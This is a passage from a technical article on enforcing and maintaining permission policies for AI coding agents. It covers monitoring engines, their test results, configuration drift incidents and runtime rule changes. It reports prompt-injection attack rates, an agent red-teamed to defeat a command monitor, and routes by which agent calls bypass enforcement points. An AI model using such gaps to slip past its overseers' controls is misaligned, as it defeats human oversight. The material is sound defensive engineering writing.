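Untrusted(e) :- WebPage(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Untrusted(earlier).
Deny(a)      :- Push(a), Untrusted(a).
```

An event is untrusted if it is a web page or depends, directly or indirectly, on an untrusted event. The last line denies any push that depends on an untrusted event. Before deciding, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything that led up to the call. If it denies the call, it returns the reason so the agent can fix the problem and try again. In one case study, FORGE blocks pushes from the Copilot Chat agent in the VS Code editor until security scans have covered every recent edit.

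FORGE draws these links cautiously by design, treating each model reply as dependent on every message in the history the model received. So once an agent has read a web page, the rule above blocks its pushes as long as the page stays in that history, even if the page is unrelated to the code.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the facts correctly. This guarantee follows from the design, not from a computer-checked proof of the code. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the code that intercepts calls, the code that builds the graph, and the monitor that evaluates the rules all work correctly. They can also use a language model to translate English instructions into Datalog, but without a guarantee that the translation is correct.

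### Permissions that run out

An owner may want to let an agent send a report only once. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that loosening such a permission can break a task that used to work. Suppose one permission allows a single message to Bob, and the next allows a single message to Alice. For each message, the engine uses the first permission that fits and has not run out. The agent writes to Alice, then to Bob, and both calls succeed. If somebody then widens the first permission to cover either person, the message to Alice uses it up, and the engine refuses the message to Bob because the remaining permission covers only Alice. The change also lets the agent send Alice two messages.

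If we compare the two versions one request at a time, starting from unused permissions, the change only loosens the policy. We have to compare whole sequences to find the broken task. Agenra's checker tries to prove that the new permissions can match every successful step under the old ones. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 policy changes they wrote. It certified all 21 that kept the old workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change, in which an open-source app builder raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten. However, a certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the report's limit from one to two preserves every old workflow but also permits a second send.

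Agenra decides on live calls with functions written in Lean, and its proofs are about those same functions, whereas Cedar's proofs are about a model of its production engine. Agenra's proofs show, for example, that no permission exceeds its limit, and that a message's text comes from a particular tool when a policy requires it. Shivakumar and colleagues trust the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, the Lean compiler, and the declarations of what each tool does. The guarantees also depend on calls arriving one at a time.

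### Running a command before allowing it

It is hard to tell what a shell command will do from its text, so *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs the command before deciding whether to allow its effects. It starts each command in a disposable layer over the file system, traces the requests the command's processes make to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. From this record, it infers which of eleven basic actions the command performed, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

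In the definition of a faithful translation, m(r) was the set of declared actions that a call can perform. Tether observes those actions during a trial run instead of guessing them from the call's text. For `npm test && cat .env`, it would record a read of the secrets file, whichever program opened it.

Tether also labels files by sensitivity and carries the labels along when data moves. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless status report. When the agent copies a sensitive inventory over the report and reruns the upload command, Tether denies the upload because the report now has the inventory's label. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as data moving between them, even when none did.

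Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that adding a rule can't override a denial, that the order of rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of their test policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. These proofs start from the inferred actions, so they assume that the operating system, the tracing, the proxy and the inference work correctly.

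Tether's developers tested the inference by generating file workflows with known results, carrying out each step with randomly chosen commands, and comparing Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones. They also told an agent to try to defeat the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the developers had fixed the gaps it found.

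### What the three engines achieved in tests

The table gives results without and with each engine where such a comparison exists.

| Test | Rule violations | Task success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, agents researching drug side effects | 40 unauthorized database accesses in 15 trials; none with FORGE | 15 of 15 in both cases | 59.4 seconds per trial; 67.3 with FORGE |
| FORGE, airline customer service | No separate count | 74.7%; 81.5% with FORGE | 67.1 seconds per task; 70.7 with FORGE |
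| FORGE, hostile instructions in tool results | 14.1% of attacks succeeded; 0.9% with FORGE | 83.7% on tasks without attacks; 62.5% with FORGE | 5.9 seconds per run; 7.7 with FORGE |
| Agenra, report delivery under attack, Qwen model | 15 unauthorized sends in 20 runs; none with Agenra | 5 of 20 in both cases | 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds per workflow, in separate tests |
| Tether, recorded coding sessions | Blocked all 344 attacks | Wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 honest sessions | Tracing slowed the tests |

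FORGE's median decision time was below one millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once. Most of the extra time in the drug research came from blocked agents having to get approval and try again.

The effect on task success varies much more. In the airline test, the agents already had the rules in their instructions, and FORGE's denials seem to have helped them correct mistakes. Average task success rose, although one of the three models did slightly worse. In the test with hostile instructions, FORGE's policy prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A stricter policy in the same engine left only 33.2% of the tasks achievable, so much of the loss depends on the rules rather than the engine.

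Agenra's trial is weaker evidence for the engine, because a handwritten guard by Shivakumar and colleagues also stopped every unauthorized send. The completion rate was just as low without a guard, so the attacks caused it. In separate trials on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even against unguarded agents.

Tether's perfect score covers only sessions in which it could follow every action. Sistla and colleagues consider 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other impossible for any formal monitor to handle, because somebody would have to judge the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Tether can block background processes and database access but can't yet follow what happens inside them. Blocking them outright would intercept another 36.3% of sessions in the first benchmark and 71.5% in the second, but would also stop honest agents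 from using them.

On the sessions that Tether could follow, Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 caught 91.6% of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of honest sessions. But Sistla and colleagues had refined Tether's policy on traces from the benchmarks, so the policy would probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar work. They also replayed recorded sessions, so a blocked agent could not try another way to finish its task.

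### Calls that never reach the enforcement point

AWS's promise covers only tool traffic that goes through the gateway. The team's policy covers reading and editing files, running tests and pushing code, all of which a coding agent does with the runtime's own tools and the shell. If the team only installed the gateway, the gateway would enforce none of the five rules.

The team could offer pushing as a remote tool behind the gateway, but the agent could still run `git push` in its shell. To block those pushes, the team has to keep the password or access key they require away from the agent. Omnigent's sandbox can withhold the GitHub key from the agent and have a proxy add it only to approved requests. FORGE can similarly add credentials to approved web requests. A push that bypasses the enforcement point then fails because it has no key, provided the agent can't access the developer's own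 key.

FORGE can monitor an action only where someone has connected FORGE to the agent's software. Palumbo and colleagues wrote connections for several frameworks, including LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, and for two common libraries for web requests. They make no guarantee about actions that bypass these connections. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven coding runtimes they studied is built on LangChain, and that Gemini CLI doesn't use Google's frameworks. So for most of these runtimes, someone would have to write a new connection before using FORGE, as Palumbo and colleagues did for their trials with Copilot Chat and OpenClaw.

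Omnigent has a simpler gap. It intercepts calls only from agents launched through it. If a developer starts Codex directly, Codex runs with whatever permissions it has on that machine, and the central policy doesn't apply.

### What an adapter still has to translate

When a call reaches the enforcement point, an adapter has to convert it into the policy's terms. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, which checks shell commands for ten runtimes, keeps all its rules in one shared core. A small adapter for each runtime converts that runtime's hook into a request to the core and the answer back. For Claude Code, the adapter attaches to the tool named `Bash`. If a later version ran commands through a tool with another name, the rules in the core would still be correct, but the hook might never call them.

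*Secure Agents*, an article on the developer site dev.to, connects Cedar to the Pi runtime with about thirty lines of code. In its example, the tool name `cancel_contract` matches the Cedar action `CancelContract` because, the article notes, the two names evolve together. That is reasonable when one team writes both the tools and the policy, but not when Anthropic or OpenAI names the tools and the team only learns about a change from the next release.

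The policy's decision also has to get back to the runtime intact. In OpenClaw, a hook can pause the agent and request approval from the user. According to OpenClaw's *Tool policy*, when the call comes from Codex through one kind of connection, that request defers to Codex's own approval request. The same "ask" decision is therefore handled differently depending on the runtime, and the team has to check that a person receives the request in each case.

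An adapter can also have the right names and still describe a tool wrongly. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that deletes several items at once but declared fewer deletions than it performs. Agenra allowed the call, including an undeclared deletion. Its proofs still held because they concern the declared effects. A runtime update could cause the same fault if it gave a registered tool a new effect that the adapter didn't declare.

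### When the small adapter is easier to check

Supporters of central enforcement can reply that checking an adapter is still much less work than checking a translated policy. For ordinary tools, I think they are right.

Translating forty rules for three runtimes produces 120 rules, and each must be correct for its runtime's patterns, precedence and defaults. A central engine needs three adapters, one for each runtime, and editing a rule doesn't change them.

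The argument holds only if the runtime passes every call to the adapter, including calls from helper agents and outside tool servers. The adapter must also block the call if the tool is unknown, an input is missing or the policy engine doesn't respond, and the runtime must block the call if the adapter itself crashes.

The team can probe each adapter for these properties. It puts a dummy secrets file in a test project, has the runtime try to read it with each of its tools, and confirms that the contents never come back. The denied read is the most important test, because a disconnected adapter can appear to work if the policy allows every test call. A permitted read then shows that the adapter isn't refusing everything, and a push shows whether "ask" reaches a person. Because all the runtimes share one set of rules, these probes only have to cover the mapping, whereas a translated policy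 would need probes for every rule in every runtime.

Shell commands are as hard for an adapter to interpret as they are for a translator. An adapter that maps `npm test` to "run the tests" is still wrong if the test suite opens `.env`. Making the adapter smaller doesn't help, because the call doesn't show which files the command will open. The team needs either something like Tether, which observes the command's effects, or a sandbox that limits them. So even with a central engine, the team would keep a short native policy for each runtime: the sandbox settings for Claude Code and Codex, and a container without the secrets file for OpenCode.

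## Configuration drift between the declared and the running policy

Even with a central engine, part of the team's policy stays in files on each developer's machine, such as sandbox settings, hooks and perhaps a full set of translated rules. These files can be correct when the team installs them and wrong a month later. Configuration drift is a growing difference between the declared policy and the one installed or in effect. In ordinary software, it has taken down a large website and cost a trading firm more than $460 million.

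### Three kinds of drift

In Claude Code, the deny rule `Read(/.env)` and the sandbox enforce the team's rule that the agent may never read `.env`. This enforcement can stop working in three ways.

The policy text installed on a machine can come to differ from the text the team approved. For example, a developer may delete a rule while trying to fix something else, or restore an old settings file from a backup.

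An update to the software that reads the copy can also change how the text is interpreted or remove something it refers to, such as a tool's name, even though the text stays the same.

A rule can be correctly written and in place without any part of the running system enforcing it. Examples are Claude Code's `Write(docs/**)` rules and sandbox settings on a machine where the sandbox can't start. A rule can be in this state from its first day, without any update or edit.

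Comparing files reveals a changed copy. It reveals neither changed software nor missing enforcement, because in both cases the files are identical.

### How reconciliation works

Reconciliation means a program repeatedly compares the declared state of a system with its actual state and corrects any difference. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs applications on a cluster of machines, is built around this idea. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares reconciliation to the way a thermostat works. The temperature someone sets is the declared state, the room's temperature is the actual state, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the room to the set temperature. iximiuz Labs' *Kubernetes the (Very) Hard Way* breaks the loop into four steps: observe, compare, act, and repeat.

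For the team's settings, the loop might look like this:

```
every hour, on every developer's machine:
    installed = the settings file on this machine
    expected  = the native policy generated from the declared policy
    if installed differs from expected:
        put expected back and notify the team
```

If a developer deletes the rule for `.env`, the loop restores it within the hour. But if a runtime update changes which files the rule matches, the loop does nothing, because the installed policy file is still identical to the expected one.

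The loop above reads only the policy settings, so it can't detect changed software or missing enforcement. To detect these, the program would have to observe which actions the runtime allows or blocks, for instance by having the runtime try to read a dummy secrets file.

If the expected policy is wrong, the loop can also do harm by installing the mistake on every machine within an hour. Claude Code combines rules from several files, so the team has to decide which of them the loop may overwrite and which belong to the developer. Kubernetes draws a similar boundary with labels, which controllers use to identify their own objects when several controllers create the same kind.

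### A changed copy: Amazon's support role

AWS's support systems use a role in customers' accounts, and a policy lists what that role may do. According to AWS (2021), a new version of the policy inadvertently included `S3:GetObject`, the permission to read files in Amazon's S3 storage service, from 23:48 UTC on December 21, 2021, until 08:23 the next morning.

AWS states that nobody used the permission and that nobody could have, because only a few tightly controlled systems can assume the role, and those systems have no function for opening S3 files. If AWS is right, the looser written policy gave nobody more access in practice.

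Comparing the policy texts would have found this change immediately, and AWS publishes every change to such policies. But customers could not have corrected it. *Leave It to The Machine*, by the security company Check Point, explains that they can't modify, detach or delete this role or its policy. AWS itself had to make the previous version, number 19, the default again, and it promised additional safeguards against granting data access by accident. AWS still edits the policy as its services change, and its documentation for the China regions records an update on October 26, 2026.

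Agent permissions can change centrally in the same way. An organization's managed settings reach all its developers, so one mistaken edit there loosens the policy for everyone. AWS's support systems, however, could not use their extra permission, because their fixed set of functions did not include reading S3 files. A coding agent with a shell is not limited to a fixed set of functions, so if a mistaken edit lets it read a directory for eight hours, it may well do so during an ordinary task.

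### Changed software: Reddit's missing label

On March 14, 2023, Reddit was down for 314 minutes after its engineers started to upgrade one of their most important clusters from Kubernetes 1.23 to 1.24. Everything seemed fine for about two minutes, according to Reddit's own review, which Gergely quotes in *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)*. The engineers then spent an hour or two trying to repair the cluster before deciding to restore it from a backup, which they had never done on a live system of this kind.

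iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — the Pi-Day outage (Reddit, 2023)* describes an outage caused by the removal of a Kubernetes label. Kubernetes attaches labels to machines, and other software uses selectors to pick machines by label. Version 1.24 removed the label `node-role.kubernetes.io/master` from the machines that manage a cluster and kept only the newer `node-role.kubernetes.io/control-plane`. Reddit's network software used a selector for the old label to choose the machines that distribute routing information. After the upgrade, the selector matched no machines, so the routes disappeared and the applications in the cluster could no longer reach one another.

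Nobody had edited the selector, so a loop comparing it with an approved copy would have found no difference throughout the outage. Kubernetes' own health checks also missed the fault. According to iximiuz Labs, the machines continued to report that they were ready because those reports don't travel over the network that had failed. A test message from one application to another would have revealed the fault at once.

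Kubernetes (2022) announced the change in April 2022, eleven months before the outage, and *upcoming notable changes in kubeadm 1.24*, a notice about the tool that sets up clusters, also gave the old and new names. Searching the cluster's configuration for the old label would have found the selector. But someone had configured this cluster by hand years earlier, and the people who built it had since left. Reddit had rehearsed the upgrade on other clusters, but they did not have this selector. In its review, Reddit therefore calls the label only the proximate cause and inconsistency between its clusters the actual cause.

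An agent's permission rule can likewise stop matching anything when a runtime removes or renames a tool. Reddit's selector failure was obvious within minutes because the site depended on it, but a deny rule that fails this way can go unnoticed for months.

### Changed software: Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American brokerage whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs its losses on August 1, 2012. (Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.)

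Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. Knight wrote new router code for a new trading program due to begin that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no field in each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, so that "yes" would mean the new program.

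Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers in stages, starting on July 27. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the installation. On August 1, seven servers read the flag as intended, but the eighth still had Power Peg and started it.

Power Peg had counted the shares already traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved that counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when an order was filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

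Here too, the text was identical and the software differed, but the fault was in the server that had *not* changed. The flag was set to "yes" everywhere, so comparing the orders would have shown no difference. Comparing the programs on the eight servers would have identified the unchanged one in seconds.

Consistency alone would not have been enough, though. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. All eight then had the old code, and the losses grew faster because all eight could now start Power Peg. The SEC also criticizes Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that doesn't depend on knowing which component is at fault. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent 97 automatic e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff generally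 didn't read them.

A team whose developers use different versions of Claude Code is in a similar position. Unless the shared settings specify a permission mode, one developer may get a prompt for a command that a model approves for another. Mixed versions are normal for the team because each laptop updates on its own schedule, whereas Knight's were an accident on servers it owned and could inspect. Every order that Knight's router sent also had an immediate financial effect, while a loosened permission has no effect until an agent makes a call that the rule should have stopped.

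### Missing enforcement: network policies without a plugin

In Kubernetes, a NetworkPolicy declares which applications in a cluster may connect to which others. An owner can write one that blocks all incoming connections to a database, send it to the cluster, and read it back. But a separate network plugin does the blocking. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a policy has no effect if the cluster has no plugin that implements it.

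minikube's *Network Policy* explains that minikube, a tool for running a small cluster on one's own computer, comes by default with a plugin that does not support network policies. With this default, a developer can confirm that the cluster accepts a policy, but every connection still goes through.

Unlike the other cases, this is documented behavior rather than a single incident, so its duration and damage vary. The policy has no effect until somebody installs a suitable plugin, and the harm depends on what the policy was supposed to protect.

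Enforcement can also be partial. If a policy permits connections to ports 32000 to 32768, a plugin that doesn't support ranges applies it only to port 32000. Since these policies list what is permitted, the plugin blocks connections that should be allowed, and someone will probably notice. Controllers also act on a declaration only after the cluster has stored it, according to Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview*. An application that starts before the plugin has applied the policy may run unprotected for a while, and Kubernetes offers no way to tell when the plugin has finished.

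The reliable check is to attempt a connection. Kubernetes (2021) describes a tool that starts a standard set of applications, applies a policy, tries the connections between the applications and displays which ones succeed. The tool helped pin down a bug in one plugin, in which certain policies caused the plugin to block legitimate traffic later, even after the owner had deleted every policy. At that point the declared and stored policies matched, because both were empty.

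Agent runtimes can also fail to enforce a declared policy. For example, an older sandbox setting can silently switch off a Codex permission profile. Testing is harder if the rule is also in the agent's instructions. An application doesn't read its NetworkPolicy, so if nothing enforces the policy, the forbidden connection succeeds and the test reveals the gap. A language model that has read "never open `.env`" in an instruction file will usually comply, so the test appears to pass even though nothing would have stopped the call. The team should therefore test enforcement with calls the model actually makes, or send the call directly to the runtime without the model.

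| Case | Kind of drift | Duration | Damage | Would comparing the policy's text have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS support role | Changed copy | 8 hours 35 minutes | None, according to AWS | Yes |
| Reddit | Changed software | 314 minutes | Site down | No |
| Knight Capital | Changed software, on all servers but one | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million | No, but comparing the installed programs would have |
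| Network policies | Missing enforcement | Until someone installs a suitable plugin | Depends on the cluster | No |

### What agent files in public repositories look like

The best available figures on how well people maintain their ag

configuration files come from Madatha, who proposed the compiler for seven runtimes and also surveyed 10,008 public GitHub repositories. The survey covered 6,145 agent files, including `CLAUDE.md` instructions, other Claude Code files, Cursor rules and Copilot instructions. For comparison, it included 24,436 workflow files for GitHub Actions, which automates jobs such as building and testing code.

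Excluding forks (copies of whole projects), Madatha found that about 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of a file in another repository. This is the firmest result because it requires no judgment about similarity. But it covers both types of file, and roughly four fifths of them are workflows, so we can't tell from it what share of the agent files are copies. In a related count that includes near-duplicates and forks, 75.5% of the matching pairs were between files from different organizations.

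Exact duplicates of a file haven't drifted yet, but they can drift when someone corrects the original, because nothing records where the copies are. Madatha compares these files to software components that projects share without declaring them.

The other two results are weaker, and Madatha calls them indicative. In the first, 58% of the agent files had a single commit, so nobody had revised them since they were added. However, the agent files had a median age of four months, against 17 for the workflows, so they have had less time to change. The gap is narrower after adjusting for age, with a median of 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflows.

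A file that nobody edits may be neglected, or it may hold a good policy that doesn't need to change. But if the runtime changes every few weeks, a file with a single commit has probably been used with several versions, and the survey can't show whether anyone checked it against them.

Madatha also found that fewer than 1% of the agent files declare permissions, compared with 33% of the workflows. This figure is based on 31 files found by a fragile search program, after Madatha removed six false matches by hand. The program may have missed others because agent files have no common syntax for permissions. The total also includes many instruction files, where one wouldn't expect permission rules, and the survey can't cover a developer's personal settings or an organization's managed ones. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 99% of agents run without permissions. Madatha also doesn't claim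 that poor upkeep of these files causes incidents.

### Approvals that outlast the task

Personal settings probably change most often, because Claude Code can save a new allow rule whenever a developer answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again".

How long an approval lasts depends on the action. According to Anthropic, approvals for file edits end with the session, while approvals for shell commands, web searches and fetching pages from a particular domain are permanent within the repository. Claude Code saves the permanent approvals in `.claude/settings.local.json`, and they also apply in worktrees, additional working copies of the same repository.

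The saved rule can also be broader than the command awaiting approval. In Anthropic's example, the agent wants to run `npm test`, and the developer can choose not to be asked again about `npm test *`, which covers the same command with any options. Claude Code shows this pattern in the prompt and offers a lasting approval only where it can display everything the approval would allow. The developer can therefore see the rule's scope, but may be thinking about the current task rather than what the rule will allow later.

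The declared policy denies commits, but the translation for Claude Code loosened that to "ask". Suppose a developer gets tired of being asked and approves all future commits. The rule on that developer's machine is now "allow". After a few dozen such answers, each developer has a slightly different policy that nobody designed, much like Reddit's clusters.

Claude Code's deny and ask rules take priority over saved approvals, so as approvals accumulate, they change only the decisions that the team left to the default. That is a good reason to write important prohibitions as explicit rules.

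The reconciliation loop above would miss all of this if it compared only the shared project file. If it also emptied the local file every hour, developers would have to approve the same harmless commands repeatedly. A reasonable compromise is to report new local rules so that the policy's owner can add them to the declared policy or remove them. Developers can also check the rules themselves with the `/permissions` command, which lists every rule and the file it comes from.

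### Lockfiles and content hashes

A program can check files on many machines against a content hash of each expected file, a short code computed from the file's contents, without needing a full copy. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing even one character produces a different hash, so two files with the same hash are, for all practical purposes, identical.

Package managers, the tools that download the libraries a project needs, use lockfiles to record what was installed, usually with hashes. Madatha's system applies the idea to agent definitions. When a developer installs a definition, the system recomputes its hash and aborts if it doesn't match the registered one. It then writes a lockfile listing the installed items, their target runtimes and their origin, and adds a keyed hash, which depends on both the lockfile's contents and a secret key. If someone later edits the lockfile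 by accident, or a merge garbles it, the keyed hash no longer matches.

The stamp does not protect against deliberate changes. By default the key is stored on the same machine, and Madatha warns that any program running under the developer's account can read it and produce a valid stamp. A coding agent's shell commands normally run under that account too, so the team should keep the reference hashes somewhere the agent can't write to, such as a server that only administrators can change.

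Madatha's system also logs each change with the time, the user and a hash of the entry. As described, the verification recomputes each entry's hash separately. It would detect an altered entry but could miss a deleted one unless each entry also included the hash of the one before it.

A hash of the settings file detects only changes to its text. An extra space triggers an alarm even though the policy is the same, and a new runtime version may change the policy without changing the hash. The lockfile is more useful if it also records the runtime version for which the team last tested the file. A version mismatch then shows that the test is out of date, even if the text hasn't changed.

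### One word in a hundred

False alarms over spaces and rephrased sentences make it tempting to measure how similar two versions are and to ignore small differences. Madatha's system does this for the text of agent definitions, using a measure called Jaccard similarity. It treats each version as a set of distinct words and divides the number of words that occur in both by the number that occur in either:

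```
J(A, B) = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B)
```

The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The system rates the risk as low at 0.80 or above, medium from 0.60 to just under 0.80, and high below 0.60.

A definition might have 100 distinct words, including the sentence "The agent may push code." Adding "not" after "may", or later removing it, reverses the rule. But the two versions share 100 of 101 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.99 and the system rates the risk as low.

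By the same formula, it takes 26 new words to bring the score below 0.80 and 67 to bring it below 0.60. Madatha's estimate for the 0.60 threshold, roughly 40% of the original length, is too low. The problem is worse in longer files because each new word changes the score less. Adding one new word to a 200-word definition gives a score of 0.995.

Some reversals don't change the score. "Run the tests freely and never push code" has the same words as "Push code freely and never run the tests", so their similarity is 1. Harmless edits can also trigger a warning. If an editor replaces 12 of the 100 words with synonyms, the two versions share 88 of 112 distinct words, and the score of 0.79 counts as a medium risk.

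Madatha prefers this measure to edit distance, the number of individual changes needed to turn one text into another, and argues that a single dangerous option should register as a structural change wherever it appears in a command. But in Madatha's figures, a command with one added word still scores far above the threshold, and Madatha acknowledges that the method is meant for larger rewrites. Madatha also describes the thresholds as defaults that nobody has tested against changes in an agent's behavior.

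Similarity is useful for finding files with a common origin across thousands of repositories, and Madatha's survey used it this way to find near-duplicates. For a policy, the team needs to detect every change and then work out what it does. Comparing hashes detects the changes. If the policy is written in Cedar, the team can use Cedar's analysis to determine their effects. No such analysis exists for instructions in plain English, so a person has to read the changed lines, even if there are only a few.

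## Runtime updates that change what an unchanged rule does

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.214, in which the common permission rule `Edit(src/**)` covers fewer files than before. The rule's text is the same, so a hash check of every settings file in a company would not have detected the change.

### One pattern with two depths

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in the `project` directory of this small tree:

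```
project/
├── docs/guide.md
├── packages/shop/src/cart.js
└── src/app.js
```

Many companies keep several packages in one repository like this, each with its own `src` directory. Before the update, an allow rule for `Edit(src/**)` matched both `src` directories. It now matches only the top-level one. In Manual mode, if no other rule applies, Claude Code makes these decisions about an edit:

| File | Allow rule, before | Allow rule, after | Deny rule, before and after |
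|---|---|---|---|
| `src/app.js` | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| `packages/shop/src/cart.js` | Allow | Ask | Deny |
| `docs/guide.md` | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The update tightened the allow rule, changing one cell from "allow" to "ask". Ask and deny rules kept their old depth. This is hard to notice in Manual mode, because edits cause a prompt anyway. In accept-edits mode, which approves edits in the working directory, an ask rule with this pattern still causes a prompt for both `src` directories.

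Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, tested the new version on a similar directory tree. The allow rule was the only rule, and the runs were unattended, so nobody could answer a permission prompt. Claude Code created a file in the top-level `src` but not in the nested one. Ishikawa didn't repeat the test on an older version, so the "before" column is based on the changelog's description of the fault.

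People write `src/**` to mean either "the `src` directory here" or "any `src` directory". Claude Code now interprets the pattern narrowly in allow rules and broadly in deny and ask rules, so a file that matches only the broad reading gets the stricter decision. A faithful translation has to preserve this behavior.

The drawback is that the same pattern now matches different files in an allow rule than in a deny rule. If the developer moves `Edit(src/**)` from the allow list to the deny list, intending only to withdraw permission for the top-level `src`, the rule also blocks `packages/shop/src`. According to Anthropic, only relative patterns with a single directory name behave this way. `Edit(/src/**)` and `Edit(**/src/**)` each match the same files in every kind of rule. The example team's translation uses the form with the leading slash, so the update didn't affect it.

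Anthropic's documentation from May already described `Read(src/**)` as covering the `src` in the current directory, without distinguishing between kinds of rule. Before the fix, anyone who wrote rules from that description got allow rules that were looser than expected and deny rules that were stricter. The update corrected the allow rules, and the current documentation gives the matching depth for both kinds.

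Whether the update brought the rule closer to a team's intended policy depends on which directories the team meant. If it meant only the top-level `src` directory, the rule was too loose before and is now exact. For a team that meant every `src` directory, the rule was already exact, and the update made it too strict. That team's developers get extra prompts, and its overnight job in don't-ask mode can no longer edit most of the packages. The team has to change its rule to `Edit(**/src/**)` to keep its policy the same.

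### The same update loosened some hooks

A Claude Code hook can have a condition, written like a permission rule, that limits when the hook runs. The July release also narrowed these conditions, so `Edit(generated/**)` now matches only the top-level `generated` directory.

Suppose a team uses a hook with this condition to block edits to generated code. Since the update, the hook no longer runs when the agent edits `packages/shop/generated`, so the edit goes through if the other rules allow it. The update therefore loosens this team's policy. A team whose hook *approves* edits under the same condition gets more prompts instead. Claude Code can't determine from the condition alone which reading is safer, because that depends on what the hook's program does.

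This part of the update is easier to find in the release notes than the change to allow rules. Anthropic (2026) lists the hook conditions under "Changed" and adds that deny and ask rules keep their depth. The change to allow rules was a bug fix, and the web page collapses long lists of fixes, so a reader who doesn't expand them may miss it, even though the decisions of allow rules changed most visibly.

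### Other kinds of change

The table sorts further changes from 2026 by the part of the permission system they affect. All are from Claude Code except the last.

| Part | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | April 17: deny rules cover more forms of the same shell command | Tightened |
| Precedence | November 6: a broad deny rule overrides an exact ask rule set for one session | Tightened from "ask" to "deny" |
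| Precedence | November 9: calls made by mods skip the user's ask rules | Loosened |
| Precedence | October 31: an organization's gateway can combine all matching policies | Depends on the policies |
| Defaults | March 7 and 10: 17 more shell utilities run without a prompt | Loosened |
| Defaults | July 22: in auto mode, the classifier decides on some dangerous deletions | Loosened, because no person has to approve |
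| Defaults | October 16: some unattended sessions start in Manual mode instead of auto mode | Mostly tightened |
| Saved approvals | July 15: a lasting approval applies to the whole repository | Loosened |
| New tools | July 18: Claude can end a conversation | Outside the permission rules |
| Rule syntax | June: deny and ask rules can test a tool's inputs | Neither, until somebody writes such a rule |
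| Invalid settings | April 10: an unknown hook event no longer disables the whole settings file | Depends on the rules in the file |
| Rule syntax | January 4: OpenCode merges two settings into one | Intended as neutral |

The November 6 change removed an exception to the order in which Claude Code checks its rules. If a deny rule covers all pushes and an ask rule for the current session names one exact push command, Claude Code used to prompt for that command and now refuses it. As with `Edit(src/**)`, the update brought the program closer to its existing documentation, since Anthropic had written in May that deny rules always take precedence. An owner who reads only the documentation would not have noticed the error or its correction.

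Three days later, precedence changed in the other direction for mods, the extensions that can also approve calls. Calls that a mod makes itself no longer raise a prompt, even if the user has an ask rule for them. Deny rules and the organization's policy still apply. An installed mod could therefore push the example team's code without anyone's approval. To prevent that, the team would have to deny pushes altogether, impose the restriction through the organization's policy, or do without such mods.

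The gateway change affects organizations that route Claude Code through their own server, which also distributes policies. If several policies matched a developer, the gateway used to apply only the first. The new "layered" mode applies all of them and merges each one over those below it in the list. Nothing changes until an administrator selects this mode, and the effect then depends on what the additional policies contain. On November 9, Anthropic changed layered mode to offer the MCP servers from every matching policy, so a gateway already in this mode serves more tools after an upgrade. Decisions on existing calls stay the same, but the added tools make new calls possible, and rules written for the old set may not cover them.

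Owners can't fully control the tool for ending a conversation, which Anthropic introduced to deal with abusive users and attempts to make the model ignore its rules. A deny rule can't remove the tool while any other tool remains, an ask rule never prompts for it, and hooks don't run before it. The tool is harmless, but it means the team's last declared rule, "deny everything else", can't be exact in any version since July 18.

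An "ask a person" rule can also change meaning without being edited, because the runtime decides what counts as a person's answer. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an independent analysis of the changelog, describes a series of updates from May to July that narrowed what counts. A message that one session forwards to another no longer carries the user's authority, and instructions from a scheduled task can't approve a pending action in auto mode.

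The June addition to the syntax lets an owner write rules that test one of a tool's inputs. In the example from Anthropic (2026), `Agent(model:opus)` matches requests to start a helper agent with the Opus model. Existing rules keep their meaning. New settings, such as one from November that denies every request that would otherwise prompt for approval, also affect only owners who use them. However, a shared file that contains these settings may have less effect for a colleague with an older version.

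### Rules the runtime can't read

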